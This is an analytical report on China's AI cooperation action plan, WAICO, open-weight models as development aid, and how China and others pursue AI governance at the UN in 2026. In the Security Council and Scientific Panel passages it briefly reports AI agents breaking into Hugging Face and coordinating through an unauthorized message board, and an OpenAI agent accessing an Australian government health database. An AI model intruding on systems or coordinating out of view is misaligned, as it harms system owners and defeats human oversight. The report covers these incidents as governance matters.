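The plan's second action is a commitment on computing power. According to the Chinese text, which Yicai's *国家发改委发布人工智能合作发展行动计划* (2026) reproduces, China wants to connect computing facilities across borders, provide "inclusive" AI computing services to developing countries, and work with other countries to build infrastructure that runs on green energy. The Chinese word for "inclusive", *puhui*, suggests something widely available and affordable. Xinhua's English-language *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) is vaguer. It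 mentions "more inclusive intelligent computing services" without saying that they are for developing countries.

The planning agency's plan does not specify the number of chips or hours of computing time, the price, the budget, the eligible countries or a date. A university in Lusaka could not tell from it whether it will be able to train a model next year. Jeres was right that China had made an undertaking, but so far it is only a statement of intent.

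The word "services" suggests that users in developing countries would get time on computers that someone else runs, possibly in China. This would be quicker and cheaper than building a data center, and a country with frequent power cuts might prefer it. But the data would leave the country, the connection would have to be reliable, and the provider could end the arrangement. The jointly built infrastructure in the plan's third sentence would give recipients more control if it were on their territory, but they would then need electricity, cooling and technicians.

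Gill suggested that experts study the data centers developing countries have already built and turn the lessons into models for other governments that want their own, with guidance on budgets, technology and suppliers. A finance ministry buying its first data center has little idea what it should pay, and this advice could save it more money than a small grant would provide.

So far, MAZU is the clearest case of China delivering compute along with AI. Zhang Xingying, who heads international cooperation at the CMA, said the package includes cloud computing power as well as models and satellite data, according to Fujian Daily's *“妈祖”跨山海 共御风和雨* (2026). The boxes and terminals add processors on site, but they forecast the weather, and a hospital or a language laboratory can't use them for its own work.

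The remaining actions in the plan cover data, open source, applications, talent, standards, safety and ethics. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) called the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list", although the planning agency did not name WAICO in it. If Trivium is right, the compute services may have to wait until WAICO has a budget and staff. The agency also published ten case studies of Chinese cooperation abroad, titled *AI from China Benefits the World*, according to Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026). The agency chose the cases itself, so they don't show how often such projects succeed.

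### Open-weight models as a form of aid

Chinese companies already help in another way by releasing open-weight models, which a country can use without signing a treaty or applying for access. The planning agency promised in its plan to support countries that build on open-source models for local needs. The CMA has begun an open-source program for Fenghe, a language model for weather services, according to People's Daily's *China's MAZU initiative expands global access to AI-powered early warnings* (2026).

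Users of a downloaded model pay no fee per question and can keep their data on their own machines. Local engineers can also change the model. Suppose Cambodia wanted a model to help farmers in Khmer. Its engineers could take an existing model and continue training it on a comparatively small collection of Khmer text and farming advice, adjusting only a small part of its parameters. Khmer-speaking agronomists would then check the answers. Adapting a model this way costs a tiny fraction of what it takes to train one from scratch.

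Cambodia's hardest task may be producing Khmer text. Chuor Porchourng of the Cambodia Academy of Digital Technology told the Shanghai forum that developing countries lack infrastructure, that training data carries cultural biases, and that good local content is difficult to produce quickly. Free model weights don't directly solve any of these problems, but they let a country spend its limited money on collecting data.

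The hardware needed depends mainly on the model's size. The memory needed to hold a model, in bytes, is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. A model with 8 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop. One with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes. Loading it would require at least seven specialized chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and serving many people at once would require more. Such chips typically cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

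A poor country can run small Chinese models on equipment it already has, but it needs outside computing power to run the largest ones. The small models are enough for many jobs. De Croo, the head of the UN Development Programme (UNDP), recommended "right-sizing models to the task" and using smaller, frugal AI where it fits, according to UNDP. A clinic doesn't need the most capable model to summarize patient notes, but a government that wants AI agents to maintain its software might need it.

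A country can also pay a hosting company to run a large open-weight model. Any host may offer the same model, so hosts have to compete on price, which does not happen when a single developer controls access. The resulting savings are important even for users who own no chips.

In DigiChina's forum on Xi's speech, Schaefer of Trivium described Chinese open-source tools as globally popular. Users in developing countries are hard to count because a developer has no record of, for example, a ministry running a downloaded model on its own servers. Download totals are also an unreliable measure, since one engineer may download a model ten times and a whole university may use one copy.

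### The charge of dependence

Schaefer argued that this popularity gives China a rare chance to make other countries depend on its "stack", meaning the chips, cloud services, models and software that make up a working AI system. On this view, WAICO is another way to steer developing countries toward Chinese technology. Once programmers have learned a free Chinese model's tools and ministries have built services around it, a Chinese supplier can be the easiest choice for the next purchase.

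This charge is stronger for some parts of the stack than for others. China can't take back a model that a government has already downloaded, but it can withhold the next version. This is a realistic concern because the media have reported that China might restrict foreign access to some open models. Cloud services create more dependence because the supplier can switch them off. The cloud version of MAZU carries this risk because it relies on Chinese satellites, models and servers. The box is less exposed because it can work alone, but it will still need spare parts and upgrades.

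Paying an American company for access to a closed model, the usual alternative, also creates dependence. The country doesn't hold the weights, and it can lose the service if prices rise or Washington changes its rules. A Chinese open-weight model gives a country more independence than that, but less than building its own model, which few developing countries can afford.

Schaefer accepted much of this reply, saying that developing countries are "priced out" of the leading American models and wary of following rules made in institutions they didn't build, and that the shortage of cheap, open American models strengthens China's position. American companies do publish some open-weight models, but the choice is limited. Schaefer considered China's offer more attractive than most of its earlier attempts to set up technology organizations, but wanted to see a broader range of countries join WAICO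 before believing that the effort was making real progress.

The reply is convincing for a country that needs something now. A weather service that couldn't forecast a flood last year is better off with a Chinese system than with none, even if that system is harder to replace later. The reply is a weaker defense of using one supplier for everything. A government can limit the risk of dependence by keeping its data in formats that other systems can read, and by testing at least one rival model before it renews a contract. Both steps require skilled staff, so the quality of the 5,000 training places also affects that risk.

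### What the UN and the United States offer

The UN offers mostly advice, training and contacts. It supports the Global AI Capacity Development Network, which links institutions in Asia, Africa and elsewhere so they can share courses and resources. Gill called the network an accelerator for capacity-building. China also takes part in it through a founding member, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University. The UN cannot supply chips on any scale, but it can help with the problem De Croo considered most urgent, which is that in most countries people are adopting AI faster than governments are learning to govern it.

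The American offer is mainly commercial. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a program to promote exports of complete AI packages, from chips and data systems to models and applications, with government help in arranging finance. Buyers could get better hardware than China can easily sell, since American-designed chips lead the market. But someone has to pay for these exports, and the program's stated aim is to extend American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' reliance on technology from America's rivals. The program can be criticized for creating dependence in much the same way as China's offer.

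The ability to negotiate may be more useful to a government than any one of these offers. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, who directs an AI laboratory at a digital university in Senegal, told the Shanghai forum that the priority should be to strengthen developing countries' ability to negotiate. A government with good negotiators could accept a weather box from China and still insist on owning the data the box collects.

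## How China takes its AI proposals into the UN

China's clearest success with AI at the UN came two years before Fu's briefing, when the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building. Other countries started most of the UN's later work on AI, and China joined or supported much of it. The UN channels differ in who takes part and how much force the results have.

| Channel | Who acts | What comes out | Force |
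|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution of July 2024 | All member states, on a Chinese draft | Recommendations on capacity-building | Political only |
| Group of Friends | Interested governments, with China and Zambia as chairs | Meetings, workshops, shared positions | None |
| Global Dialogue | Governments, companies, researchers and others | Discussion at regular sessions | None |
| Scientific Panel | 40 experts | An annual report and shorter briefs | Evidence for governments to use |
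| Security Council | 15 states, five of them with vetoes | On AI, debates so far | Can bind every member state |
| Exchanges on military AI | Governments | Statements of position | None |

### The 2024 resolution on capacity-building

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, without a vote on 1 July 2024. China drafted the resolution, more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the United States supported it. In March 2024 the Assembly had adopted an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, also without a vote and with China's support. In *以联合国为“主渠道”的全球人工智能治理进程* (2026), a study of the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI, the Fudan University researchers Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji interpret the two resolutions as a sign that both powers accepted the UN's coordinating role.

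The resolution recommends that governments and UN agencies help developing countries with AI, but it is not legally binding and provides no funding. It covers only non-military AI. It also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. China can quote that phrase against export controls, although the text does not mention them.

So far China has used the resolution mainly as a credential. In Shanghai, Xi listed it among the "international public goods" that China had provided, and in the thirteenth point of the chair's statement, China asked countries to keep carrying it out.

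The resolution's practical effect is harder to establish. Jiang and Jiang cite a July 2025 UN survey that found 729 AI projects, 79% more than a year earlier, across 53 parts of the UN system. The resolution may have encouraged some of them. But the American resolution and the Global Digital Compact also encouraged such work, and UN agencies had their own reasons to try a popular technology.

### The Group of Friends

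China and Zambia set up a UN group of friends on AI capacity-building in late 2024. Having an African co-chair helps China present the group as a joint project of developing countries. Any member state can start a group of friends. These groups have no formal powers, but they give their organizers a mailing list of sympathetic delegations and a reason to meet them regularly.

At the meeting on 5 May 2026, Fu said the group had held four open meetings, as well as three workshops in China that nearly 200 representatives of member states had attended in total. He also announced a regional workshop for Africa and the Asia-Pacific, to be held in Zhejiang province at the end of the month and co-hosted by the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. Because UN staff help run the workshop, it has a more concrete link to the UN than most of the group's work.

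The May meeting was about using AI to strengthen engineering. China Daily's *China calls for stronger cooperation over AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Chen Jiachang, vice-minister of science and technology, said China was promoting AI governance within the UN framework. The participants came from more than 50 countries and international organizations, according to Fudan University, and experts presented work on specialized subjects such as deep-space computing. Delegates praised the group. They also said they hoped for cooperation frameworks and practical measures, and other delegations made much the same request at Fu's briefing in July.

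The group can also prepare positions for bodies that do have a UN mandate. Fu told the meeting that the group's members should work together to advance the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and to make sure that Global South countries could take part effectively. If thirty delegations propose similar wording in a negotiation, they have a better chance of getting it into the text, but there is little public evidence that the group has done this yet.

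China has since added a second group with a wider focus, the Group of Friends of Global Governance, which began work at the UN in December 2025. Fu said in February that its core mission included advancing the Pact for the Future, the broad agreement to which the Global Digital Compact is attached.

### The Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel

These two bodies have a stronger mandate than the Group of Friends because the whole Assembly created them. Governments called for both in the Global Digital Compact. Costa Rica and Spain then led the negotiations on how the bodies would work, and the Assembly adopted the terms by consensus in August 2025. China supported the result but did not originate either body.

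The Panel's 40 members assess the evidence, and the Dialogue gives governments a place to discuss it. Neither may deal with military AI. Jiang and Jiang concede that starting with civilian uses makes agreement easier but warn that a "minimum" consensus could keep governance shallow if the UN never goes further.

The first Dialogue ran for two days in Geneva and closed on 7 July 2026, ten days before Xi's speech in Shanghai. According to Xinhua, Guterres called for a global governance mechanism and said that any future agreement must be worthy of the world's trust and put safety first, especially children's safety. Annalena Baerbock, president of the Assembly, cited reports that 99% of deepfakes are sexual and that 96% of those target women and girls. Participants asked for a move from abstract ethics to implementation.

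There the Panel presented its annual report, which its members had written in three months. Song Haitao, who later attended Fu's briefing, led a presentation on the management, governance and reliability of AI. He said infrastructure and frontier models are so unevenly distributed that countries of the Global South generally cannot evaluate systems, audit their safety or set standards. In his view, AI agents have widened the gap, but open-source models can help these countries adapt the technology to local needs.

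This point applies to safety as well as development, because a government that can't test a model has to accept the developer's word that it is safe. Song, who runs an AI research institute in Shanghai, also told the meeting that China was building AI capacity systematically through the UN. That remark is closer to a government talking point than to a finding of an independent panel.

Chinese universities use the Dialogue too. Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance held a side event in Geneva with the Simon Institute, a Swiss organization that works on long-term governance. Xue Lan, dean of the Tsinghua institute, argued at the event for open scientific cooperation. Events like this can keep experts talking when their governments are not, though the events play no part in decisions.

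The second Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, will be the first chance to see whether governments take up the Panel's findings or only deliver new national statements.

### "Important", "central" and "main channel"

Within two weeks in July, Chinese speakers and texts gave the UN's role several different names. The Chinese originals explain some of the differences.

| Speaker or text, 2026 | English wording | Chinese wording, where published | What it refers to |
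|---|---|---|---|
| Fu, 5 May | "central role" | | AI development |
| Shen Jian, 15 June | "appropriate role" | | Military AI |
| Xi, 17 July | "important role" | 重要作用 | The UN, in a passage on governing AI |
| Chair's statement, 17 July | "central role" | 核心作用 | Global governance as a whole |
| Wang Yi, 17 July | "primary role" | | AI |
| Fu, 31 July | "main channel and the main platform" | | Governing AI |
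| Fu, 23 September | | 主渠道作用, "role of main channel" | Governing AI |

Xi's phrase is the weakest of those about civilian AI, and the official English translation weakens it further. In the translation, Xi asked countries to "recognize the important role" of the United Nations, which a government can do without taking any action. The Chinese verb phrase, *qieshi fahui*, means something closer to "give real effect to".

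In the chair's statement, the stronger-sounding word "central" describes the UN's role in global governance generally. The Chinese text, which ifeng published in full, refers to the UN's core role in global governance before expressing support for its two AI bodies. Chinese diplomats often use the word this way. In a press conference on 1 May, transcribed in the United Nations' *Press Conference* (2026), Fu spoke of the UN's central role in the international system while discussing wars and the UN Charter. Four days later he applied the same word to AI, so the usage isn't strict.

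The English translation of the chair's statement also differs slightly from the Chinese in saying that China supports the Dialogue and the Panel in playing their "due roles", which could suggest that they should stay within certain limits. The Chinese says only that they should play a role.

"Main channel" is China's established term for the UN's role in AI governance. China put it into official conference documents in 2024 and 2025, and China Daily reported that Zhou Haibing of the state planning agency used it again a month before the conference. Jiang and Jiang define the term most carefully. They say the main channel joins separate mechanisms, aligns their norms and provides public safeguards, with the active cooperation of others and without exclusive control. They place it between a "leader" with strong regulatory power and a "coordinator" with only technical duties.

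That definition allows for WAICO. None of these expressions implies that governments must negotiate AI standards at the UN first, a rule that would have limited China's freedom to work elsewhere.

Xi was therefore probably not demoting the UN when he called its role "important". His foreign minister called it "primary" the same day, and Fu returned to the usual formula in New York. Xinhua's Chinese readout of the July briefing omitted the formula and had Fu speaking of the UN's "broad platform", but the agency included the full formula when it reported his speech in September. The change to "appropriate" for military AI does matter, because China has not offered the UN the leading role in that area.

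### What Guterres asked for in Shanghai

At the opening ceremony, Guterres called China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success" and credited China with helping to advance the 2024 resolution, according to *Secretary-General*, the UN's text of his speech (Guterres, 2026). But he also told the audience, a day after the WAICO signing, that the Global Dialogue already provided the table at which every nation needs a seat.

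He made requests on capacity, safety and sustainability. On capacity, he asked for full support for a UN-supported network for AI capacity-building and for a Global Fund for AI, which he was about to recommend. More than 20 countries, including China, had already nominated centers to the network. He also said that developing countries must get affordable computing power, open models they can adapt and training for the people who will use them.

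China can meet the second and third of these requests fairly easily. The first costs more, and a global fund would test China's preference for giving help directly. Any country that pays into a common fund, including the United States, gives up some control over who benefits and which company supplies the equipment. Guterres did not say how much anyone should contribute.

On safety, he asked for common approaches to testing, risk assessment and responsibility, because AI systems cross borders. He said that human rights must be protected, that humans must keep control over "every life-and-death decision", and that no AI system should reach a child before it has been proven safe. The last demand is stricter than anything in the chair's statement. Read literally, it would keep today's general chatbots away from children, because nobody has proven them safe in that sense.

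His speech differs most clearly from China's texts in its treatment of human rights. The term does not appear in Xi's speech or in the English version of the chair's statement, which mention people's well-being, workers' rights and the equal rights of countries. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that he fully endorsed Xi's propositions in his meeting with Wang Yi, but that report should be read with his condition on human rights in mind.

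He called on every major AI company to disclose the full environmental footprint of its systems and to power them with renewable energy by 2030. The disclosure request covers Chinese companies as well as their American competitors. He praised several countries, mainly China, for already requiring data centers to use more renewable power each year, and he asked all governments to follow. The chair's statement says that countries should monitor AI's environmental impact but contains no disclosure request for companies.

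Guterres wanted governance to be "inclusive, networked, and anchored in international law". The word "networked" leaves room for organizations such as WAICO. He has no power to impose any of this, and his speech does not commit the host or other member states. It is useful because it gives diplomats a public list to compare with later promises.

### Military AI

The UN discusses military AI separately, partly because the Dialogue and the Panel are not allowed to discuss it. The Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject on 24 December 2024, and governments held informal exchanges with the same title as the resolution in June 2026. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, spoke at the exchanges on 15 June, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

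Shen called military use of AI an irreversible trend. He wanted governments to put risk prevention first and build an inclusive framework by consensus. He said that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control "at all times" and that the UN should play an "appropriate role".

China may have chosen that modest word because a major military power has little reason to let a forum of 193 states decide how it may fight. Insisting on consensus has a similar effect, since it lets any government developing such weapons hold up the rules. However, a treaty that the main military powers refused to join would restrain very few of these weapons.

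The meaning of human control is also unsettled. In September Fu told the Security Council that humans must always hold the final power of decision. A commander who approves an operation but lets a machine choose the individual targets might meet that standard. This seems less likely to satisfy Guterres, who asked for control over every life-and-death decision. Shen's wording could be read either way.

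### The Security Council

China held the Council's rotating presidency in May 2026, which gave it considerable influence over that month's debates. At his press conference on 1 May, Fu listed the UN Charter, the Middle East, African stability and development, and better working methods as priorities, but not AI. China's one special event was a debate on the Charter on 26 May.

Journalists asked mostly about the war in Iran that day, which may have left no room for AI. But the General Assembly is also an easier place than the Security Council for China to promote its proposals. Every country has one vote in the Assembly and developing countries are in the majority, while the United States can veto any resolution in the Council.

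France used its own presidency of the Security Council to hold a meeting on 23 September about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes it as the Council's first specifically on these risks. According to the center, France argued that the subject belonged before a body responsible for peace and security because AI gives more people access to expertise that could be used in a cyber, biological or chemical attack.

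AI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, which made the danger more concrete. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a government health statistics database.

Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and agreements to promote systems that are safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast incident reporting, common standards for measuring what models can do and secure channels for sharing threat information. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to evaluate frontier models and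 check that others comply.

Fu's speech covered risk at more length than the published accounts of his July briefing. According to Xinhua, he asked countries to improve regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to address AI's inherent and secondary risks. This was close to the speakers' requests on incidents, but Fu did not describe a reporting system or say who would run it.

He also returned to the complaint about technology restrictions that was missing from the July accounts. He said that every country has the right to choose its AI products according to its needs and the market, and that exclusive "small circles" that force others to take sides would split technical standards, leave systems unable to work together and so endanger global security. This framing suited the audience because it turned a commercial grievance into a matter for the Security Council. The argument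 is plausible for incident response, where engineers in different countries need to read each other's warnings. It is weaker against export controls in general, because two countries can share a reporting format without selling each other chips.

The meeting was a briefing and imposed no duties. The Council could adopt binding rules on frontier AI only if neither China nor the United States vetoed them.

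### The American objection

The United States led the first AI resolution in March 2024, but its position has changed considerably since then. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI, a statement that Jiang and Jiang cite as a direct blow to work through the UN. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against.

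Kratsios kept to this position at the Council's meeting in September 2026. He said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, Xinhua reported, and that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. In the second remark, he accepted talks but ruled out giving an international body authority over the results. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that the United States rejected international controls while China called for shared governance.

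There are decent arguments for the American position. Most UN members have no frontier laboratory, so they could vote for restrictions that would burden only a few other members. Some would like to use safety rules to control speech. The UN is also slow, while new models appear every few months. Jiang and Jiang, who want a stronger UN, admit some of these problems. They say responsibility for AI is scattered among departments that may end up competing, most of the UN's AI instruments are voluntary, and the search for consensus keeps sensitive questions from being discussed.

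Bengio made the main opposing argument when he told the Council that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI. The Australian database is a good example. Australia can punish misuse on its own territory, but it has no say in how an American company tests its agents before release. Kenya would be in the same position if a Chinese agent caused the damage. Such countries have a reasonable claim to be heard, even if a UN regulator is the wrong way to satisfy it.

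The United States does make agreements about AI when it can choose the partner. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal on AI incidents between the United States and China as one of the main developments of the September session. Two governments can agree faster than 193, and these two host most of the leading developers. But if another country suffers an incident, the two may not tell it what they have learned.

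### Europe and the developing countries

European governments generally want the UN to do more on AI. The European Union welcomed the Global Digital Compact in 2024, and Barrot urged countries at the Security Council to make rules together within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI. He said developers should make their systems more capable only as fast as people learn to understand, assess and control the risks. Britain asked for transparency from AI companies and better preparation for accidents.

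The EU has not waited for the UN and has passed its own AI Act, which sets binding rules for companies that sell in Europe. Jiang and Jiang suspect it of trying to secure the power to set norms before others do. That may be part of the motive, but a parliament that wants to protect its citizens can hardly postpone legislation until China, Russia and the United States agree on a text.

Russia favors the UN for a different reason. According to Xinhua, its deputy ambassador told the Council that states should decide on controls at the national level, and that international dialogue should be inclusive, based on consensus and between governments. This would give companies and independent researchers a smaller role than they have in the Global Dialogue. China shares the preference for national choice, but Fu, like Xi before him, also asked for a global framework "at an early date", which the Russian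 statement did not.

Developing countries that have stayed out of WAICO hold different positions. Costa Rica helped negotiate the Dialogue and the Panel, and did not sign the WAICO agreement in July. India is not among WAICO's known members, but it belongs to BRICS, whose leaders declared in July 2025 that international AI governance must rely on the UN system because it is fully inclusive and representative. Paraguay voted with the United States against appointing the Panel.

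For many of these governments, the UN's most useful work is less visible than its debates. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, helps countries assess how ready they are for AI. Nearly 100 had finished, started or planned an assessment when Jiang and Jiang wrote. Jiang and Jiang say the results have influenced policy in Kenya, Cambodia, Egypt, India and Mauritius. Colombia's constitutional court cited UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics when it ruled on judges' use of generative AI. A small country can get this kind of help without joining WAICO or taking a side in the rivalry between China and the United States.

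### What has changed since the briefing

In the general debate that opened the General Assembly's new session in September, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. These figures indicate interest in AI, but a head of state can mention it without supporting any particular rule. Shortly before the debate, Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

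The Scientific Panel began responding to events, which was a more lasting change. As the session opened, it published a thematic brief on the Hugging Face attack, describing how the agents had coordinated through an unauthorized message board. This gave governments without their own AI safety institute an account of the attack from a UN body, which they would not have had a year earlier.

The main new text is a Russian draft, which the Assembly's Second Committee approved in late November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The committee handles economic questions and includes every member state. Russian media gave 42 abstentions, but EconoTimes relied on the UN's press release. China was not among the draft's co-authors, which were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, according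 to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026).

The draft supports the work of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). Sputnik reported that the draft calls for better access to AI for developing countries and says AI should not become the exclusive privilege of a few states or companies. The draft excludes military uses and says governments must respect and protect human rights throughout an AI system's life cycle.

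Much of this is close to texts that the Assembly has adopted without a vote, yet 57 countries voted against it. The United States objects to UN governance of AI in general. European governments support both UN bodies, so the EU must have had another reason. They may have disliked particular wording, or feared that a Russian text would reopen terms that everyone had accepted in August 2025. Many are also reluctant to give Moscow a diplomatic success because of its war in Ukraine. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said the supporters wanted a digital future free from the "diktat" of certain countries and corporations.

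Even if all 38 WAICO members voted for the draft, at least 41 of the 79 votes in favor came from outside the organization. Yet the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, has 134 members, so at least 55 of them did not vote yes. An appeal to fairness for the Global South evidently does not guarantee its votes, and China would run the same risk if it ever put a contested text of its own to the Assembly. In 2024 it avoided that risk by negotiating until nobody objected.

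The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December. Since the same states vote in both places, they will probably adopt it unless Russia's opponents persuade many supporters to change sides. If adopted, it would be a recommendation, like China's 2024 resolution, but without the authority of consensus.

Since July, China has mostly repeated itself. At the Security Council, Fu again called the UN the main channel, asked countries to align their strategies, rules and standards, and invited them to join WAICO. He also warned that AI must not become a game for rich countries and rich people, a line he had used at the Group of Friends in May. Only his argument that divided standards endanger security sounded new.

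WAICO's dealings with the UN have consisted only of meetings and expressions of goodwill. In the chair's statement, China said only that the organization would keep in touch with other international bodies and "explore appropriate forms of cooperation". In August, Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese foreign ministry's AI coordinator, spoke in Xi'an at a UN dialogue on AI and human development, which UN Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed attended, according to *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs* (Sun, 2026). Such events keep Chinese officials in regular contact with UN leaders but give WAICO no formal standing at the UN.
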